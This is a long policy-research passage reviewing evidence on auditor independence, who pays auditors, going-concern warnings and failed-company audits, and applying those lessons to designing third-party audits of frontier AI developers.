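Auditors' caution depends partly on what they think a court will do. Kadous and Mercer (2012), in *Can Reporting Norms Create a Safe Harbor?*, gave 749 mock jurors a case against an auditor, varying the precision of the accounting standard while keeping the client's accounts the same. The effect on verdicts depended on how aggressive the accounts were and on what other companies in the industry did. Professional Judgment Matters' *The Effects of Accounting Standard Precision, Auditor Task Expertise and Judgment Frameworks* (2012), a blog post on this research, explains that a vague standard can expose auditors to more liability when the client departs from industry practice. Auditors therefore have a reason to treat common practice as a substitute for a precise rule.

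Managers may encourage the same habit. In Boyle's experiment with 191 managers, they perceived auditors working under less precise standards as better when those auditors appealed to industry norms. Industry norms are a poor basis for early warning in frontier AI, where they reflect the practices of only a handful of competitors. If none of these companies tests for a danger, an auditor can accept the omission and still look reasonable, but has no precedent to cite when objecting to it.

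A follow-up experiment, *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?*, found that vague standards led to more second-guessing when the client's accounts were conservative and less when they were aggressive. Fear of juries would therefore give auditors less reason to be strict with aggressive accounts when standards are vague. However, in *Accounting Guidance Flexibility, Auditors' Ethical Characteristics, and Blame*, investors judged auditors' ethics more harshly under less precise guidance after a bad outcome, so auditors may still fear for their reputations.

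### Why the results seem to conflict

A vague standard puts whoever has to justify a position at a disadvantage. An auditor who objects to a client's accounts must show that they are wrong, which is hard without a clear rule. Nelson describes a survey of 93 audit partners in which Gibbins and colleagues (2001) found that unambiguous standards gave auditors more power in negotiations. But a finance officer who proposes an aggressive accounting treatment expects to have to defend it, and a vague standard offers less protection than a threshold that the company has met.

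A vague standard can lead a company's managers to attempt less and its auditors to stop less of what they do attempt. In the 2002 survey, auditors let through 49% of attempts under precise standards and 61% under vague ones. At those rates, a vague standard leaves fewer uncorrected accounts only if it deters more than about a fifth of the attempts that clients would otherwise make. Nobody counted the attempts that clients decided against, so the survey can't show whether vague standards deter that many.

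The effect of a vague standard also depends on what the person applying it fears. In most experiments, auditors had a reason to please the client, and a vague standard let them do so. When the main risk was a lawsuit, a vague standard made them stricter. Uncertainty can also encourage caution without a change in incentives. Nelson and Kinney (1997) found that auditors reported more conservatively when probabilities were ambiguous than when they were exact. *The Effect of Uncertainty About Future Accounting Standards on Financial Reporting Quality* found that preparers made less biased estimates when the standards might change, even though this went against their financial interests.

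Precise rules fail most clearly when a company can plan around them. If a law required an audit only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer could train a model just below the limit. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside computer would be harder to avoid this way, because the developer doesn't plan the access. Precise rules therefore seem safer for incidents than for thresholds that a developer can anticipate, although a developer could still dispute whether the access was unauthorised.

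Nelson recommends combining vigorous enforcement with standards too loose to offer a safe harbour. This fits the worked example of an auditor's reporting decision, where a higher penalty had more effect under a vague standard than under a rule that did not cover the problem. Without vigorous enforcement, vague criteria for AI audits would recreate the conditions in which financial auditors sided with their clients.

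Guidance can make a principle more specific without turning it into a rule, but its writers need to choose examples carefully. Clor-Proell and Nelson (2007) found in *Accounting standards, implementation guidance, and example-based reasoning* that when a standard came with an example, practitioners tended to treat their own case the same way as the example. If AI guidance gave examples only of adequate testing, auditors might too readily conclude that the testing they were reviewing was adequate.

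### From accounting rules to warnings

Most of these experiments vary the criteria, but early warning also depends on the auditing standard and the reporting threshold. Participants usually receive the relevant facts in a short written case, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an auditor would have found the problem. They measure how aggressive the accounts are or how juries vote, not how long before a collapse someone raises a concern. *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence* (Maksymov and Nelson, 2017) comes closer to the auditor's own work by varying the size of the sample the auditor had tested, but it also studies jurors' judgments after the event.

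Research on probability words is more relevant to the reporting threshold. Amer and colleagues (1994) asked audit managers what probability they attached to expressions such as "probable" in an accounting standard, and the answers varied widely. A second study found that the meaning of "probable" also shifted with the type of case, in ways the standard's writers had not intended. A phrase such as "substantial doubt" could well have the same problem. But Nelson reports mixed results on whether numbers produce more agreement than words, with more agreement for numbers in one study and for phrases in two. If a law required AI auditors to report any risk above 10%, they would still have to estimate the risk.

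Two experiments from 2002 dealt with going-concern judgments directly. Beeler and Hunton found that audit partners were more inclined to read the evidence as favouring a company's survival when they had underbid for the audit and needed to keep the client, or when they saw good prospects of selling it other services. Wilks found that audit managers leaned towards their partner's preliminary view, particularly when they heard it before looking at the evidence. Nelson describes such distortion as unintended and unconscious, so penalties for deliberate silence would not necessarily remove it. A simpler precaution would be for the lead auditor not to share an opinion until the rest of the team has assessed the evidence. Other experiments in the review suggest that making auditors justify the accuracy of their decisions also helps. Auditors who had to do so documented more relevant information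 and gave less undue weight to whatever they had seen last.

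## Evidence on who chooses and pays the auditor

Audit partners in Beeler and Hunton's experiment judged a client's chances of survival more favourably when they needed to keep that client. In real markets, this pressure comes from the client's freedom to hire a different auditor the next year. A few studies compare auditors who face this pressure with auditors who don't, and the most rigorous took place at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

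### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

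*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new scheme and left the other 240 under the old one.

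Plants in the new scheme had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

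Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old scheme, without warning the auditors. The table gives figures for the two groups, derived from the estimates by Duflo and colleagues. Its last row is the difference between the first two.

| | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit in repeat measurements | 44.3% | 38.5% |
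| Readings over the legal limit in audit reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

On these figures, auditors reported about 35% of violations under the old scheme and 86% under the new one. Both rates would be somewhat lower if auditors also reported some violations that didn't exist. The percentages combine the finding and reporting links of the early-warning chain, because an auditor who never takes a measurement can file the same report as one who takes it and hides the result.

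Vague criteria can't explain the false reports, since the legal limits were exact numbers. The limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so an auditor who wanted to please a client knew to report a number below that. Under the old scheme, 73% of audit readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

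Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new scheme than at plants in the old one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The new scheme also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the scheme. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

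The regulator's penalties help explain this pattern. It issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than 50%, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave mild violators little reason. The size of the average drop in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old scheme account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated drop to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

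The reform had no clear effect on whether plants submitted an audit. Roughly 30% of plants in each group didn't, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. Even a better-paid, more honest auditor cannot warn anyone about a company that avoids the audit.

### Why nobody knows which part worked

The researchers tested all the changes as one package because they had too few plants to test each change separately. The package reduced the income an auditor would lose by reporting a problem and increased the chance of being caught hiding one. The trial can't show how much either change would have achieved alone.

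Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. And without checks, auditors could simply keep the higher pay or pass some of it back to the plant. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

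There is some evidence about which parts of the new scheme mattered. Reported pollution at plants in the scheme fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy-based pay began. Plants under the old scheme showed no similar jump. This suggests that the pay mattered, but every auditor in the new scheme became eligible for it at the same time, so another change at that point could have caused the jump. The repeat measurements may also have had their own effect. Audit firms that had recently had a client's readings checked became more accurate at plants under the old scheme, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

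A law that copied only one part, such as paying AI auditors from a central fund, therefore might not produce similar results. Even the full package might become less effective over time. The trial lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the measurements could eventually collude with the auditors.

### Random inspections and inspectors' judgment

Random checks worked less well on plants than on auditors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second trial with an Indian environmental regulator, this time of government inspections. J-PAL's short account of the design, which has the same title, reports a sample of 960 plants in Gujarat, of which 481 received extra inspections. Each of those 481 was certain to get one in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or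 about three a year. The regulator's staff carried out the extra inspections but could not choose which plants to visit.

The extra visits doubled the inspection rate, yet plants complied only slightly more. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the regulator chose. When free to choose, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues modeled these choices and estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

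That ratio depends on the model's assumptions, but the trial itself found that the random visits were poorly targeted. The regulator had poor information about pollution, so its judgment was far from perfect, but it still targeted visits better than random selection did.

This is a problem for any auditing standard that consists only of a fixed list of checks. An auditor who must give every item equal time may have none left to follow up a suspicious incident. But the inspectors in the trial worked for the regulator, and an auditor paid by an AI developer could use the same freedom to check only areas where it expects to find no problems. A standard could reduce both risks by requiring a minimum set of checks and reserving some of the auditor's time for following up suspicions.

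Random checks still make sense for monitoring auditors, because an auditor who can't predict which readings someone will repeat has a reason to be careful with all of them. Finding the worst polluter is a different task, and information about where to look helps with it.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict of interest when they assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between these dates to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

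S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain the rise, because it would probably have affected Moody's ratings too. The rise was also limited to bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

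The effect was modest. Jiang and colleagues estimated that ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. A change of that size would rarely make an alarming rating look safe. The comparison also doesn't show whose ratings were more accurate, as S&P may have been too harsh before. But it is unclear why S&P would have corrected that harshness only where it had more to gain.

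Later studies had similar results. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared a rating agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang, also cited there, found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The difference between the teams predicted later downgrades, so the agency had some of the information it needed to give an earlier warning.

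Having someone other than the audited company pay can replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which the paying investors' position biased participants' ratings. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the result. Insurers or rival developers who paid for AI audits would also have their own interests.

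PPI, a think tank, argues that credit ratings paid for by issuers give the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even in the mortgage-related markets at the centre of the 2008 crisis, securities with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the agencies could rank securities by risk, but they could still have rated all of them too generously. Early warning depends on the level of the rating as well as the order, because someone has to recognise when a risk is too high.

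### What factory auditors report

Many companies use private auditors to check conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. Auditors also reported fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience, had less training or was all male. The same researchers had reached similar conclusions about training, experience and all-male teams in an earlier paper, which *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014) summarises.

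These are associations in audit records, and fewer reported violations could mean there were fewer violations to report. A supplier that pays for its own audit may run a better factory, and a factory may have fixed whatever the auditor found on the last visit. The Gujarat trial avoided this problem by repeating the measurements. Its results make it more plausible that payment affects what factory auditors report, but they don't show whether familiarity does.

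Embedded assessors learn more about a developer by staying longer, but they may also become more sympathetic to it. Rotation may not be enough to prevent misreporting, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were misreporting on a large scale. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than one year may be preferable where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business, as is probably the case with frontier developers. Training assessors seems a safer choice than rotating them frequently, since experienced and well-trained teams reported more violations.

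### Whether reputation and liability are enough

Defenders of having the auditee pay rely on an argument like DeAngelo's, that a dishonest auditor risks losing other business. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a paper on credit ratings, mentions the same argument about rating agencies but cites several studies that found the source of payment still affects the average level of ratings.

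Reputation may have had some value even in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence from a companion study that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this premium was too weak to prevent widespread false reporting. They expect reputation to work better in markets with few auditors, though they add that in the United States, reporting has not stayed reliable without regulatory oversight even in very concentrated markets.

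Formal penalties were just as weak under the old scheme. An auditor could lose its certification for filing a false report, but the regulator considered the audits useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Hackenbrack and Nelson's experiment, in which auditors became stricter when clients were riskier, is better evidence that liability restrains auditors. The two results are compatible if penalties restrain auditors only when they expect someone to check their work.

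The Gujarat results may overstate how much payment influences financial auditors. Large accounting firms have more to lose in court than a small pollution-testing firm, and their clients' investors have a strong reason to sue. The results may apply more closely to small AI evaluators.

### A market with few clients and few auditors

About half a dozen developers would buy most frontier AI audits, and few organisations are qualified to do them. The conflict of interest is likely to be at least as strong in this market, because a specialist auditor could hardly afford to lose a client.

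Random assignment is less useful when there are few auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 participating audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. But if only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, and one of them already sells it consulting services, the developer can easily guess which auditor it will get. An auditor may also treat this year's client gently because it hopes to work for that company later. Even without random assignment, a regulator could stop a developer from dismissing its auditor by appointing the auditor for a fixed term.

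Paying auditors for accuracy would also need a different design. The Gujarat formula ranked auditors against each other, which makes little sense with only three auditors, so a regulator would have to reward accuracy against a fixed benchmark. The threat of striking off a bad auditor is weaker too, because the regulator might have no replacement.

A central fund would be easier to run because it would collect money from only a few companies, but setting the fee would be harder. The Gujarat researchers could estimate the cost of an audit from the regulator's list of sampling charges, but no comparable list exists for examining a frontier developer's security or its internal use of models. If the fee is too low, auditors will have the same reason to skip work as auditors did under Gujarat's old scheme.

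Repeat checks carry over well to the parts of an AI audit that involve measurement. A second team could rerun a test on the same version of a model, or recount the security incidents in a company's logs. Checking 20% of audits would cover only about one developer a year, so it would be better to check a sample of findings from every audit.

It is much harder to check an auditor's view that a safety framework is adequate. A second team can only offer a second opinion, and if the criteria are vague, both opinions may be defensible. Precise limits made it possible to prove that reports by Gujarat's auditors were false, even though they didn't keep the auditors honest. AI audits with vague criteria would lack much of that protection, even if a central fund paid for them.

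The trial also relied on a regulator that was willing to act. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits had their utilities disconnected at least once. Developers have less reason to change their behaviour if an honest audit goes to an organisation with no such powers.

Finally, the Gujarat auditors measured existing pollution, whereas AI auditors would often have to warn about harm that has not yet occurred. The developer may also have changed the model by the time a second team arrives ten days later.

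## How often financial audits warned before companies failed

Financial auditors already have to warn about a harm before it happens. Every year they consider whether the company they are auditing will survive, and researchers can compare their warnings with what happened next.

### How auditors decide whether to warn

A company normally prepares its accounts as a "going concern", which means its managers assume that it neither intends nor needs to close or shrink drastically. Under ISA 570, the international auditing standard on going concern, the auditor gathers evidence on whether this assumption is appropriate and whether there is a "material uncertainty" about the company's ability to continue. Typical signs of trouble are late payments to suppliers, falling revenue and growing dependence on expensive short-term loans.

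A company can receive a clean opinion and a warning in the same audit report, because a material uncertainty does not make the accounts wrong. If the company has disclosed the uncertainty properly, the auditor approves the accounts and adds a separate paragraph that draws attention to it. If the disclosure is inadequate, the auditor objects to the accounts themselves. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may refuse to give an opinion.

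*Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (Geiger, Gold and Wallage, 2021), a review of 172 research papers, reports that auditing standards around the world require a warning when there is "significant" or "substantial" doubt about a company's survival. The two thresholds may differ. UK auditors must warn of a material uncertainty that "may cast significant doubt" on a company's future, even if it will probably survive. American accounting rules tie "substantial doubt" to the word "probable". Read literally, the UK rules could require a warning about a company with a one-in-three chance of failing when the American rules would not.

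The threshold also depends on how far ahead the auditor looks. International accounting rules require a company to look at least 12 months beyond the end of its financial year. If the auditor signs the report four months after that date, only eight months of the minimum period remain. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, reviewed companies' disclosures and found that some companies had chosen a period that ended before a large debt repayment or a test of their loan conditions. An auditor who looked no further ahead than the company did could miss these risks.

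### The UK's 250 largest collapses

The best-known recent count is *Reward for failure* (Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, 2024), from the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield. It covers the 250 largest publicly traded UK companies, by last reported revenue, that went into liquidation between 2010 and 2022. For three-quarters of them, the auditor's report on the final set of accounts gave no warning, meaning it contained no paragraph on material uncertainty, no equivalent paragraph under another name, and no objection to the accounts.

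| Auditor | Share of failed clients warned |
|---|---|
| KPMG | 38% |
| Deloitte | 36% |
| PwC | 23% |
| EY | 20% |
| All other firms | 17% |

The ranking of the firms is less reliable than the overall figure. Over 40% of Deloitte's failed clients had liabilities greater than their assets, against 24% of EY's, so Deloitte's auditors had more obvious cases to warn about. Brackley and colleagues therefore advise caution, although they still write in their summary that EY "performed worst" of the four. The Big Four audited about two-thirds of the sample, an average of roughly 40 companies each. If each firm had audited that many, the gap between KPMG and EY would be about seven companies.

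Auditors often gave no warning even when a company was visibly weak. Sixty-six companies had negative net assets in their final accounts, and auditors warned about 26 of them. Thirty-nine of the 66 had also made a loss that year, and auditors warned about 20 of those 39. A company with negative net assets can survive if a parent company or a patient lender supports it, but all of these companies failed. An earlier study by the same group found warnings for only two of 15 failed energy suppliers.

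Brackley and colleagues think a lack of information was rarely the reason auditors gave no warning, because auditors complained of insufficient evidence or otherwise objected to the accounts in only eight of the 250 audits. However, an auditor whose client has hidden a problem doesn't know that evidence is missing, so the eight cases show only how rarely auditors thought they lacked information.

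Timing could also explain some of the missing warnings. A company whose finances deteriorate quickly may collapse before its auditor signs the next annual report, which might have contained a warning. This still counts as a failure of early warning because investors heard nothing. Stricter auditing would not have fixed that, but more frequent reporting might have. Annual audits of frontier developers would have the same weakness more severely, because a developer can train and release several models between reports.

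Brackley and colleagues argue that auditors should have warned about nearly all the companies that failed, except where directors withheld important information or something unforeseen happened. They think the threshold should be low because a warning is not a prediction. This is a reasonable position on what the standard should achieve, but it goes further than the standard does. In their summary, they write that auditors must warn if they believe there is a risk of bankruptcy. Almost every company has some risk, but the standard requires a warning only when the uncertainty is material.

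### The accountants' reply

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, did not dispute the count of missing warnings, but replied that audit quality had improved since the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. It cited the FRC's inspections, which had found a rising proportion of good audits. It also complained that the researchers had said too little about company directors and about the government, which had dropped several planned reforms. One was an annual Resilience Statement, in which a company would have explained how it was managing its risks over the short, medium and long term.

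The inspection results are weaker evidence than ICAEW suggests. At the seven largest audit firms, the share of inspected audits that were good or needed only limited improvement rose from about 71% in 2020/21 to 77% in 2022/23. But inspectors judge whether auditors followed the standards, and following them doesn't guarantee a warning. Brackley and colleagues point out that the FRC's results were improving up to 2017, shortly before Carillion collapsed. The FRC does not disclose which companies' audits needed improvement, so outsiders cannot check whether its inspectors had approved the audits of companies that later failed.

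ICAEW's objection is partly valid if the study is used to describe current practice, because the headline figure pools 13 years of failures and many of the audits predate the changes that followed Carillion's collapse. Adam Leaver, who co-wrote the study, welcomed those changes but doubted whether they went far enough. He also acknowledged that directors commit the frauds and often take auditors by surprise.

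### Missed failures and false alarms

Every company in the Sheffield sample failed, so the sample contains no false alarms. An auditor who put a warning in every report would have scored 100%, even though the warnings would have been useless. A fair assessment of auditors would also include companies that survived.

Academic research on going-concern warnings covers both groups. Carson and others reviewed this research in 2013, and Geiger and colleagues updated their review with studies up to September 2019. Researchers call a warning about a company that then survives a "Type I error" and a failure without a warning a "Type II error". Geiger and colleagues keep these labels but stress that neither outcome is necessarily the auditor's mistake.

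Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 companies fail in a year, that auditors warn about half of these, and that 85% of the companies they warn about survive. The 50 correct warnings are then 15% of all warnings, so there are about 333 warnings, of which about 283 are false alarms.

| | Failed | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 50 | 283 | 333 |
| No warning | 50 | 9,617 | 9,667 |

These auditors gave no warning before half of the failures, and most of the companies they warned about survived. Yet a company with a warning was about 29 times as likely to fail as one without (15% against 0.5%). False alarms outnumber correct warnings mainly because failure is rare. The auditors warned about fewer than 3% of the companies that survived.

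Auditors could catch more failures by warning at a lower level of doubt. The next table adds two invented thresholds to the example, one stricter and one looser.

| Degree of doubt required | Warnings | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Medium | 333 | 50 | 50 | 283 |
| Low | 1,000 | 75 | 25 | 925 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 25 more failures but adds 208 false alarms, or about eight for each additional failure caught. Lowering it from medium to low catches another 25, with about 26 false alarms for each. The ratio rises because auditors have already warned about the companies in the most obvious trouble.

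Which threshold is best depends on the harm from each kind of error. Let p be the chance that a company fails, M the cost of a missed failure, and A the cost of a false alarm. A warning is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × A

which is the same as p > A ÷ (A + M). If a missed failure is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, auditors should warn whenever the chance of failure exceeds about 5%. In the example, they would then choose the medium threshold over the low one. If a missed failure is 100 times as costly, the cut-off falls to about 1% and the low threshold is better.

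The same reasoning supports a low reporting threshold for the most severe AI risks, where M could be enormous. But the formula assumes that each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm. If a regulator received hundreds of warnings a year and nearly all were false, its staff might stop reading them carefully, and the next correct warning would be less useful. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend for confidential reports to a regulator with enough staff to investigate them than for public alarms.

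Better evidence, unlike a lower threshold for issuing warnings, can reduce both false alarms and missed failures. An auditor who learns that a bank has secretly agreed to extend a company's loan can avoid a false alarm, and one who learns that the bank has refused can give a warning that the published accounts alone would not justify.

Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that clients who receive a warning and survive are significantly more likely to change auditors. The risk of losing a client gives auditors a reason to set a higher threshold for warnings than investors would want.

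Regulatory fines do little to counter this in the UK. Brackley and colleagues calculate that from 2015 to 2022, fines for poor audits averaged 0.16% of the Big Four's revenue and 0.85% of their profits. Sanctions can take five years or more and are often discounted by 25% to 35%. The largest fine on an individual Big Four partner was £500,000, while the average partner earned £872,500 in 2022. These figures exclude lawsuit settlements, so they understate the full penalty for a bad audit, but they suggest that fines alone give a firm little reason to risk losing a client, especially when at least three-quarters of the firm's revenue comes from services other than audits.

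### Whether warnings add to public information

Auditors see contracts, forecasts and correspondence that investors don't, so their warnings should contain information that investors couldn't have worked out themselves. Gutiérrez Caro, Krupa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* They used data from 1996 to 2015 to compare auditors' warnings with statistical models that predict which companies will default on their debts.

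On their own, the warnings predicted defaults about as well as a model based on financial ratios, such as how much a company owes relative to what it owns, which is disappointing given auditors' inside access. However, the warnings and the models identified partly different sets of companies. When Gutiérrez Caro and colleagues added the warnings to a model that already used both ratios and stock-market data, the number of predicted defaults rose by 4.4%. In the example above, a model that caught 50 failures would catch about two more.

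The comparison is somewhat unfair to auditors, because a model can give every company a probability of failure and update it whenever the share price moves, whereas an auditor normally gives a yes-or-no answer once a year. A company just below the threshold for a warning gets none, just like a healthy company. The report may therefore leave out some of what auditors know, and a graded statement of concern could preserve more of it.

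Public data on frontier AI are much poorer than public data on listed companies. Outsiders cannot assess a developer's security from quarterly figures, and no market price reflects the chance that a model escapes human control. An AI auditor with good access would therefore probably add more to what outsiders know than a financial auditor does.

### Whether warnings cause failures

Auditors sometimes hesitate to warn because they fear the warning itself will cause the company to fail. Lenders might refuse to renew loans, and suppliers might demand cash in advance. Geiger and colleagues describe this as a common concern about clients in financial distress.

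The fear is exaggerated if it means that a warning usually causes a company to fail. In the example, 85% of the 333 companies with warnings survived, so warnings caused at most 15% of the 333 to fail. Warnings could still have caused some of the failures. If 40 of the companies would have failed anyway, warnings caused the other ten of the 50 failures, but the table would be the same as if they had caused none.

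Auditors warn about weaker companies, so comparing companies that received warnings with those that didn't cannot show whether warnings cause failure. A better test would compare equally weak companies whose auditors differ in how readily they warn. The default models cannot show causation either, because warnings would improve predictions if auditors knew something the market didn't, but also if the warnings pushed companies into default.

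Share prices suggest that warnings inform investors. *Information Transfer of Bankruptcy Announcements* cites earlier findings that a bankrupt company's shares lose more value when no warning came before the bankruptcy. It also reports that rival companies' shares fall significantly further when there was no warning. Investors seem to take an unexpected bankruptcy as bad news about the whole industry, or about the reliability of its audits. A warning spreads some of the fall in prices over a longer period. But warnings may also do harm, because a lender can use the same information to decide to withdraw its funding.

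Warnings can also prevent failures, for instance by frightening directors into raising new money, though the statistics then count these rescues as false alarms.

This dilemma is less serious for most AI risks. Telling a regulator that a model can help design a biological weapon doesn't make the model any better at it. But a public report of an unfixed security weakness could attract attackers, so auditors would need a way to warn the authorities privately.

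### When the rules or their enforcement changed

Changes to the rules could show how much warnings depend on wording and enforcement, but the effects of those changes are hard to separate from those of other events at the time. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 mainly changed enforcement. It created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms but left the "substantial doubt" test in place. The Act followed the collapse of Enron and a recession, so auditors had new reasons to be afraid and many clients had weaker finances. Counting warnings before and after the Act would mix these effects. The count would also need to include false alarms, since frightened auditors can catch more failures just by warning more companies.

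The UK revised its version of ISA 570 in 2019, and the revision applied to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2019. The first full-year accounts under the revised standard therefore ran to the end of 2020, by which time most of the period covered by the Sheffield study had passed. The study's pooled figures cannot show whether the revision led to more warnings.

The FRC's review of going-concern disclosures examined 20 companies, and ten more in less depth, for financial periods ending between December 2020 and March 2021. Many did not acknowledge that they depended on a government lending scheme set up during the pandemic. Others left out transactions after the year-end that affected how much cash they had. Some did not tell readers that deciding whether a material uncertainty existed had been a close judgment.

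These findings apply more directly to directors than to auditors, because the FRC was reviewing what companies disclosed. Brackley and colleagues nevertheless take them as a sign of widespread audit failure. The findings also show that changing the auditing standard alone would have a limited effect, because auditors start from an assessment that managers have written.

The newest international version, ISA 570 (Revised 2024), applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it has no track record yet. It counts the 12-month minimum period from the date the company approves its accounts, so the period will no longer have partly expired before the auditor signs. It also requires every audit report to include a section on going concern, so auditors will have to state a conclusion where they could previously stay silent. The test is still "material uncertainty", which has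 no numerical threshold.

### Auditors and fraud

Going-concern judgments depend on roughly honest accounts, but auditors uncover only 3% of corporate frauds, according to Association of Certified Fraud Examiners figures cited in Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025).

The 3% figure covers only frauds that somebody eventually discovered, and it excludes frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred. Auditors also look for misstatements large enough to matter to the accounts, so they have little reason to look for padded travel expenses. Their share of large accounting frauds could well be higher than 3%. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on an ordinary audit to expose deliberate concealment.

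The auto supplier First Brands collapsed in September 2025 under more than $10 billion of debt that complicated transactions had masked. Its auditor, BDO, had given it a clean opinion six months earlier. BDO told Bloomberg Tax that it had not known about the company's off-balance-sheet financing, and that auditing standards acknowledge a high risk of missing fraud when managers deliberately mislead the auditor. Even if BDO is right about the standards, its audit gave First Brands' lenders no warning.

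Under international rules that take effect in 2027, auditors will have clearer instructions to look for fraud that could significantly affect the accounts and to respond when they suspect it. Similar changes in the United States were uncertain in late 2025 because of a leadership change at the PCAOB. Some specialists want audit firms to go further and assign a forensic accountant, who is trained to investigate fraud, to every audit. This would cost more, but it would directly address the problem of detecting fraud, whereas a lower reporting threshold doesn't help when the auditor never discovers the fraud.

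Audit firms sometimes act on suspicions without telling the public. After several scandals, EY began using more outside information, including short sellers' reports, and assigned forensic specialists to some riskier audits. The firm told Bloomberg Tax that its affiliates had turned down work as a result, including for some entities that "later faced publicly documented issues". Those decisions protected EY, but a firm that quietly declines a client gives investors no warning, and the client can look for a less careful auditor. A frontier AI developer could also look for a less careful auditor, unless auditors had to tell the regulator why they refused or abandoned an audit.

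## Five financial collapses and what their auditors missed

Failure statistics show how often auditors gave no warning, but rarely why. Inquiries into single collapses can reveal more, because investigators could often read the auditors' e-mails and working papers. In each of the five cases below, the auditor's last annual report was clean, and journalists or short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) had publicly raised doubts before the collapse.

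| Company and auditor | Last clean annual report | Collapse | Time between | Early public doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (Arthur Andersen) | February 2001 | December 2001 | 9 months | Journalists and short sellers, from 2000 |
| Lehman Brothers (Ernst & Young) | January 2008 | September 2008 | 7½ months | A short seller, by spring 2008 |
| Carillion (KPMG) | March 2017 | January 2018 | 10½ months | Short sellers, by 2016 |
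| Wirecard (EY) | April 2019 | June 2020 | 14 months | Journalists, from 2015 |
| Silicon Valley Bank (KPMG) | 24 February 2023 | 10 March 2023 | 14 days | Short sellers, January 2023 |

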